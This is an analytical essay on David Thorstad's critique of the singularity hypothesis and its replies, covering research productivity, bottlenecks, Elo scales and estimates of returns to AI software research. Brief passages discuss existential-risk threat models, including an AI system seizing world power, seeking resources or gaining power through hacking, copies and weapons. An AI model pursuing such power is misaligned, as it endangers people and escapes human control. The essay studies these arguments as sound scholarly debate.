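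Thorstad's main empirical argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and each later catch takes longer. American regulators approved more than 40 drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%, so yield growth per dollar fell by nearly half. The case closest to AI is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because companies put in far more labour and capital.

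Thorstad accepts that machines would be better than people at mastering a large body of existing knowledge, and that the need to do this is one reason research gets harder. He argues that research would still get harder for machines, because easy discoveries run out no matter who makes them. This seems right, but it doesn't follow that growth would slow down, because the number and quality of the researchers could rise faster than the difficulty. The same forum commenter made this objection.

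Semiconductor research effort rose eighteenfold over 43 years, while hardware performance doubled about 21 times, so each doubling needed only about 14% more effort than the one before. After ten further doublings at that rate, hardware would be a thousand times better, and the next doubling would need less than four times as much effort as the first of those ten. If better hardware increased the supply of artificial researchers by more than 14% per doubling, and research effort were all that mattered, progress would accelerate. Drug research looks much less favourable to acceleration. Thorstad's evidence establishes that research productivity usually falls, and the remaining dispute is about how fast it falls compared with the growth in effort.

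Thorstad's bottleneck argument is that progress may depend on more than research effort. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of a process's running time become instantaneous and the rest stay the same, the whole process runs only ten times faster. He doubts that well-studied algorithms have much room left for improvement, and notes that better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, which will not quickly become thousands of times more efficient.

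Thorstad writes in his summary that one bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an explosion. That is true of growth towards infinity, but a bottleneck could still allow growth that most people would call explosive. Suppose that AI capability doubles every 18 months, and that machines then speed up the whole process tenfold before a bottleneck prevents any further speedup. If improvements don't get harder to find, capability would double every 1.8 months and grow a thousandfold in 18 months, about as long as it takes in Bostrom's hyperbolic example.

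His argument from physical limits also relies on Moore's law. Denser circuits overheat, new chip factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. In the published version he adds that people may sometimes find ways around such limits, but he expects growth to slow while they look. We find this the least informative of his arguments. Growth must stop at some point, but we can infer little from a limit on transistor size about how many chips people can build or how much better the software can get.

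### Chess ratings and the choice of scale

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared performance with computing power in five fields and found that exponential growth in computing power went with only linear improvement in each.

| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Data points |
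|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more Elo points | 31 |
| Go | 246 more Elo points | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points on a scale from 0 to 100 | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration | Drilling success up by 43 percentage points | 33 |

Some of these results rest on little data. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found computing power figures for only five models. They planned to study four oil companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and they distrusted the data for the third.

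Some of the scales are also bounded. A protein score cannot exceed 100, a success rate cannot exceed 100%, and a forecasting error cannot fall below zero. A bounded measure cannot show sustained exponential growth, whatever happens to the ability it measures. The remaining two measures, the board game ratings, have a different problem.

Elo is a logarithmic scale. It predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, and a lead of D points means that the stronger player should score 10^(D/400) times as much as the weaker one, counting a draw as half a win. Every 400 points therefore multiplies the expected odds by ten. A gain of 242 points multiplies them by four, so in chess ten times the computing power brought four times the odds against any fixed opponent. Thompson and colleagues also found that chess programs gained 37.6 points a year on average. This is linear growth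 in Elo, but in odds it is exponential growth of about 24% a year, with a doubling roughly every three years. (The Go figures are harder to convert, because the ratings come from players' ranks and handicaps.)

Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, cited the same linear trend in chess ratings as evidence against the intelligence explosion, calling Elo the natural measure of chess skill. Elo is a natural measure for predicting games, but its zero point is arbitrary, so we cannot use it to say whether one program is 10% better than another. This matters because the argument over growth is about percentage gains.

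Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure that shows exponential improvement. The odds behind the Elo ratings are such a measure, at least for chess. They do not show that intelligence grows exponentially, since a program with four times the odds is not obviously four times as intelligent. Even measured in odds, performance grew more slowly than computing power, so part of Thorstad's claim holds. The stronger claim that exponential inputs bring linear gains at best fails because it depends on the choice of scale, the difficulty Chalmers had raised about rescaled measures of intelligence. The LessWrong post *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* defends the logarithmic scale by arguing that it best matches IQ. But IQ doesn't support statements about ratios either, so someone with an IQ of 150 is not 50% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100.

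Thorstad has a better argument about transistors. The number on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. Anyone who says that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware must say that computers became about 33 million times more intelligent over that period. If that is true in some sense, they must still explain why a further thousandfold increase, in the same sense, would bring godlike powers. This is a dilemma for his opponents, because a scale generous enough to make fast growth easy to find also makes that growth less impressive.

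In footnotes to the published version, Thorstad considers two findings from recent machine learning. The first is scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. He notes that these relationships are well short of hyperbolic growth and allow any one input to become a bottleneck. The second is that some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow. He accepts this, but says that a series of sharp jumps to superintelligence would need a separate argument.

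### His replies to Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers had supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that one observation cannot show that a relationship holds over many generations of machines, especially an observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. Restating the example purely in terms of design ability does not help, because it is not obvious that Turing's computers could design anything, and his own design ability may have been far above average.

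These objections seem decisive against the example, though they don't show that the proportionality thesis is false. Thorstad also ends his quotation just before Chalmers's fallback argument about speed. Thorstad's doubts about hardware bear on that argument, but he never discusses it directly.

Thorstad divides Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance into three groups. Some are plausible stories that support much less than Bostrom needs. Engineers might quickly simplify the first brain emulation, for example, but Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns soon afterwards. An AI might absorb the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge and it "has only taken us so far". This reply is somewhat weak, since no single person has read it all. Other reasons, such as a single software insight that leads straight to superintelligence, merely restate the hope behind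 the hypothesis.

Finally, Thorstad argues that Bostrom misreads Moore's law. Bostrom's example of hyperbolic growth assumed that capability had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort rose eighteenfold and that intelligence grew far more slowly than hardware. He concludes that recalcitrance has been increasing, even for hardware.

The part about hardware is wrong on Bostrom's own definition, which counts effort per unit of improvement. From 1971 to 2014, effort rose 18-fold, but at one doubling every two years the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold. Each unit of effort was therefore adding over 100,000 times as many transistors at the end as at the beginning. It was the effort per *doubling* that increased. If I stands for hardware capability, recalcitrance fell roughly as 1/I^0.81, where Bostrom had assumed 1/I. Putting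 this into his example, with the same starting rate, gives

dI/dt = k(1 + I)I^0.81,

which reaches infinity after about 23 months instead of 18. So the eighteenfold fall in productivity, taken alone, hardly changes Bostrom's result.

Thorstad's case depends almost entirely on his other claim, that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. Suppose each doubling of hardware adds one unit of intelligence, and a machine contributes research effort in proportion to its intelligence. Each unit then takes 14% more effort than the last, while the machine's contribution rises only in equal steps, so growth eventually becomes very slow. If the contribution depends instead on how many machines are running and how fast, it can rise in proportion to the hardware, and growth accelerates. Finding out which assumption is closer to the truth would take evidence about how much research machines get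 done, which chess ratings don't provide.

### How much Chalmers needs

Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than the one Chalmers defended. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI and decades for each later step. Intelligence could increase a hundredfold over 30 years with steady growth of about 17% a year, or a doubling every four and a half years. Thorstad treats a thousandfold increase in 20 years as too slow for an explosion, but it would fall well within the time Chalmers allowed. The blog post *When Is “Soon”?* draws a similar contrast between Chalmers's "within centuries" and the scenario in which a harmless-looking machine in a basement takes over the world after a weekend.

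Chalmers also needed only enough growth for a hundredfold increase, or 49 generations at 10% each. Evidence that growth must eventually stop counts against him only if it would stop before then. But in his 2012 reply he defined a singularity as "a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence", so the growth cannot be too slow. Even over centuries, diminishing returns could still defeat his argument. Thorstad's objection that research keeps getting harder therefore applies to Chalmers as well, but his warnings about hyperbolic growth apply mainly to Bostrom.

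Readers of the forum summary argued over whether growth has to be sustained. One thought a few days of it might be enough, since the break in history would come when people were no longer the most intelligent agents. Someone replied that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a discontinuity, and that one or two great leaps would no longer be recursive self-improvement. This is a reasonable defence of the definition, but someone worried about losing control to machines may care very little whether the process that led to it fits that definition.

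### Consequences for existential risk

Thorstad thinks that doubts about growth should weaken the best-known argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. According to that argument, intelligence will rise so quickly that one system gains power over the whole world. Its proponents think this would be dangerous because almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, and most goals give an agent reason to seek power and resources. Without such rapid growth, it is much less clear that a single system would get so far ahead.

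In 2022 he applied this to published estimates of the risk by 2100, including those of the philosophers Toby Ord (10%) and William MacAskill (3%). He said the estimates had no firm scientific basis to the extent that they relied on this kind of reasoning. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Someone could accept that the hypothesis is undersupported, give it a 5% chance, and still consider that a serious risk.

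By 2024 several authors, including the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, had argued for existential risk without assuming an explosion. Thorstad welcomes these efforts, and in the published version he describes three hurdles that they face:

- If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to show that one system would come to dominate the world.
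- If AI systems have more ordinary powers, such as hacking, money and access to weapons, someone has to show how these could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall short of that.
- If the danger is far off, it is less urgent to act now. Safety methods designed for today's systems might be useless for later ones, just as methods for the old logic-based programs might be useless for deep learning, and later generations will be richer and better informed.

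The hurdle about powers seems the most serious, because clearing it requires a concrete account of how a catastrophe would happen. The hurdle about urgency is weaker. Slow growth after the human level does not mean that AI will take long to reach that level, and Thorstad has granted that it may get close. Dangerous systems could arrive soon without any explosion, leaving little time to prepare.

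## Replies to Thorstad and evidence from AI research, 2024 to 2026

Most of Thorstad's critics accepted that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Their main reply, which came from growth economics, was that the supply of artificial researchers may grow faster than the difficulty of research.

### Harder research can still go faster

One critic argued in a 2024 forum discussion of Thorstad's paper that standard models of economic growth, which assume strong diminishing returns to research, still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can replace people in most jobs and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers.

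Suppose AI workers can do every job, including building the computers that run AI workers. Output is then proportional to the size of the workforce times the level of technology. If a fixed share of output pays for new AI workers, the workforce grows at a percentage rate proportional to the level of technology. Any technical progress, however slow, therefore raises the percentage rate of growth. This holds only while nothing else, such as energy or raw materials, runs short.

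A defender of the paper replied that Thorstad had never called diminishing returns a decisive obstacle. They were one of his five reasons for doubt, and he was asking for a positive argument strong enough to outweigh all five. The defender also said that an economic singularity is a different subject from a technological one, and warned against confusing *accelerated* growth, which has moved to a higher rate, with *accelerating* growth, whose rate keeps rising. The warning is useful because the critic had also mentioned economies growing ten times faster than today's, which would not by itself be a singularity. Treating economic and technological singularities as separate subjects is less convincing, since economists generally think new technology drives long-run growth.

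Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies the same reasoning to software alone. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, holds the number of computers fixed and uses a standard equation for the production of ideas:

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)E^λ

Here A is software efficiency, for example the hours of human-equivalent research that a given amount of computing produces, and E is research effort. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ sets the overall pace. The returns to research, r = λ/β, are roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

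If AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because doubling the software's efficiency lets the same machines run twice as many AI researchers. The percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises as software improves if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. With λ = 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

At r = 1.5, each doubling of efficiency needs about 1.59 times as much research as the last. But the workforce has also doubled, so the work takes only 0.79 times as long. At r = 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times as much research, so even a doubled workforce takes 1.35 times as long.

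| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time to improve a thousandfold, if the first doubling takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.59 times | 0.79 times | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 10 years |
| 0.7 | 2.69 times | 1.35 times | 53 years |

Research gets harder in every row, but progress still accelerates in the first. That row is a counterexample to a claim Thorstad made on his blog, that if each doubling of intelligence is harder than the last, the pace will slow even when self-improving AI does all the research. His journal article avoids this mistake.

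Stating the question in terms of efficiency also helps with the problem of scale in Chalmers's proportionality thesis, because it is fairly clear what it means to get the same result with half the computing power. But r describes growth in the amount of research machines can do, and connecting that growth with intelligence requires a further argument.

### Estimates of r

In the semiconductor figures that Thorstad relied on, performance doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled just over four times, which implies an r of about 5. For the whole American economy, Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 0.32, and Epoch AI's replication gave 0.25. If AI research had an r of 0.25, each doubling would take eight times as long as the last, and software alone could not sustain an explosion.

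Software is the relevant case, and the best data come from chess. Developers of the open-source program Stockfish record how many Elo points each change adds and how many tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI converted the Elo gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, which avoids the problem with using Elo ratings to measure growth. It then compared this progress with the number of tests and estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is slightly below the threshold of 1, but the standard error is too large to rule out a value above it.

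Epoch AI's median estimates are also above 1 in four other fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic problems. The last two count against Thorstad's suspicion that well-studied algorithms have little room left for improvement. But for each field, the researchers had only an average rate of progress and a count of people publishing papers, so they were in effect updating a vague prior on a single data point. The vision figures also concern the cost of training a system, and the reinforcement learning figures concern how much experience it needs, which are not quite the same as the cost of running an artificial researcher.

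Epoch AI gives more weight to chess and does not think the data are strong evidence for a software singularity. It adds that hardware and software have historically improved at similar rates, perhaps because faster machines let researchers try more complex ideas. If so, software progress might slow once hardware stopped improving. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also calls the evidence mixed, but accepts that returns could plausibly be high enough for hyperbolic growth. Eth and Davidson (2025) are more optimistic, arguing in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The estimates seem to justify taking an explosion seriously, but are too imprecise to show that one is likely.

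### The weak and strong hypotheses

In July 2025 the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini announced *Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper written with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, which brought these estimates into the philosophical debate. It begins with the general idea that rapid progress will follow once AI systems can contribute to AI research. The strong version of the hypothesis adds demanding assumptions about growth, like those Thorstad attacked. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that the weak version, which omits these assumptions, is nearly as worrying for safety, has much better arguments behind it and faces less compelling objections. They then use machine learning data and a new mathematical model to defend the strong version too.

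Progress can be alarming even as it slows. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each doubling would take longer than the last, yet software would still become 16 times as efficient in less than seven months. Machines also might not need to be vastly more intelligent than people to be dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini point out that AI systems could also gain power through sheer numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because people give them power. Similarly, according to the abstract of a talk, *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but self-improvement could credibly change AI in ways that matter for safety within a short time.

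Thorstad dislikes this move. In an interview recorded in October 2025 for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he called the weak hypothesis "an entirely different claim" that needs its own discussion. Without naming Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, he complained that people were using the word "weak" to back away from what advocates had said. He said that until very recently everybody agreed that the hypothesis was about accelerating growth, and he cited the definition in the 2012 *Singularity Hypotheses* volume.

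Thorstad is right that an argument for the weak claim doesn't support the strong one. His account of the hypothesis's history is less accurate, because Chalmers allowed decades for each step after human-level AI. A defender who gives up the claim of hyperbolic growth may therefore be returning to Chalmers's version.

Thorstad also thinks that people who say their arguments don't need a singularity often assume one later. Many of them believe that the risk of extinction is high now but will fall steeply and stay low for a very long time. Their usual explanation is that AI will become capable enough to deal with every other danger, but Thorstad argues that it would need a singularity to become that capable. This seems a fair challenge to anyone who assumes only the weak hypothesis when arguing that AI is dangerous, but something much stronger when arguing that it will protect us.

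In the interview, Thorstad conceded that "there are counter models" of growth and mentioned Epoch AI's, but said he more often received other kinds of response. He did not say what he thought was wrong with the counter models.

### Copies of one researcher

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson assume by default in their model that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software). A reader objected that a company staffed by copies of one engineer would have all of that engineer's blind spots. The reader argued that science depends on disagreement between people with different training and ideas, and that asking a chatbot the same question five times does not produce ideas five times as good. The reader added that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in accuracy.

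Kirk-Giannini replied that copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so gains in accuracy on a single task are a poor comparison. He gave the example of a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava would start with identical ideas, but they could retrain and develop new ones. A company that kept hiring people instead would run out of the best candidates and have to accept weaker ones. He concluded that copies would be roughly as useful as additional hires, though he granted that this is not true by definition.

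Comparing copies with hires is appropriate because the estimates of r come from human research, where extra staff also differ in quality and duplicate each other's work. But the comparison is easier to believe for ten Avas than for ten million. If copies added even modestly less than hires, growth might not accelerate. Suppose doubling the number of copies multiplies useful research effort by only 2^0.6, or about 1.52. At r = 1.5, the next doubling needs 1.59 times as much research, so progress slows slightly. With this discount, r would have to exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, for growth to accelerate.

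The same reader found mistakes in the figures the paper cited. The paper gave an r of 1.51 for linear programming, but the reader took the source's central estimate to be 1.08. Kirk-Giannini acknowledged two errors. One was a misplaced decimal point, which turned the lower end of a range from 0.82 into 0.082 and made the paper's case look weaker than it was. The other was that he had meant to use a set of simpler estimates, which he thought less sensitive to the choice of model. The choice between estimates matters more than the decimal point, because at an r of 1.51 each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, while at 1.08 it takes 0.95 times as long, which is close to ordinary exponential growth.

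### More than one feedback loop

All these calculations hold hardware fixed. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three loops, in which AI improves software, improves chip technology and produces more chips. It estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50%, 65% and 80% respectively, and considers acceleration even more likely when the loops work together. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, and the two higher ones are for loops that depend on factories.

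Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, mathematically model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Technological feedback runs between fields of research, and economic feedback arises because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, by which they mean faster than exponential, if the two together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

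Two feedback loops can together sustain accelerating growth even if neither could alone. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI does all the research on software and chips, and that any improvement in either field enlarges the research workforce in both by the same proportion. Growth then accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1, so 0.7 for software and 0.4 for chips would be enough. The assumption about chips is generous, because a better design adds to the workforce only after the new chips have been manufactured and installed.

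In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent trends, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. As with Solomonoff's equations, the infinite result cannot be literal. The simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, so it doesn't predict when that will happen. The 5% figure suggests that a small amount of automation in other sectors could push a software feedback loop past the threshold if it is already close.

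### Bottlenecks and the evidence from current AI

The simple model counts research in interchangeable units. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this oddly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much research a unit of computing produces on those tasks.

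An explosion from software alone requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of computers has to cover more and more tasks, with no increase in the amount of artificial labour. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and growth accelerates in the long run only if both are above 1.

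This gives Thorstad's bottleneck argument a precise form. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, and artificial labour is unlimited, research can go at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times as fast as people could manage alone. Here σ measures how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of work on another. Suppose AI can do nine-tenths of the tasks. If extra work cannot make up for a shortage at all, σ is 0 and the limit is a tenfold speedup, as in the usual version of the argument. At σ = 0.3 the limit is about 27 times, and at Tadepalli's value of 0.61 it is about 370 times. Bottlenecks therefore do limit research speed in this model, but how much they limit it depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

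Tadepalli estimates progress in capability from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On the software and research tasks in Tadepalli's data, this length had doubled every four to seven months. Tadepalli assumes that the share of research tasks above a given length falls as a power of that length. If the share were inversely proportional to the square root of length, for example, models that could handle tasks four times as long would leave people with half as many tasks.

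METR's trend is strong evidence that AI is taking on longer work. It is much weaker evidence of self-sustaining growth, because a constant doubling time is exponential growth, and companies were adding computers and staff throughout the period. Tadepalli allows for these additions by dividing the rate of progress by the growth of research inputs. AI companies also report that AI has sped up their own research, but a doubling of a laboratory's speed doesn't show whether a further improvement in AI would produce another speedup of the same size.

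Tadepalli's central estimates are as follows:

| Kind of progress | Estimated returns | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

In simulations that draw each input from its range of uncertainty, an explosion occurs 49% of the time. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

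The 49% estimate comes from a model with a limited scope, and is not the probability of a singularity. The model covers the computing that runs artificial researchers, but not the computing they need for experiments and for training new models. Either could be a bottleneck, so the figure may be too high for software alone. However, the model also holds the number of chips constant, and real growth could use more. The central estimate also implies slower acceleration than the word "explosion" suggests. In the simple model above, if r is 1.07 and the first doubling takes a year, a thousandfold improvement takes a little over eight years, compared with ten at a constant rate.

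Tadepalli's condition concerns the long run and assumes that returns stay constant however advanced the technology becomes. Thorstad would most want to question this assumption, and there is some reason to doubt it. Tadepalli notes that AI researchers have already used up some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicated text from training data and better balancing model size against the amount of data. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Thorstad in calling sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption. It predicts that obstacles will bend the growth curve into an S-shape long before growth becomes infinite, but says that nobody knows when they will take effect, because the automation of AI research has only just begun.

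The timing makes a large difference. Suppose r starts at 1.5 and falls steadily by 0.1 with each doubling of efficiency. Growth would stop accelerating after five doublings, when software was 32 times as efficient as at the start. Progress at its fastest would be slightly less than twice as rapid as when it began.
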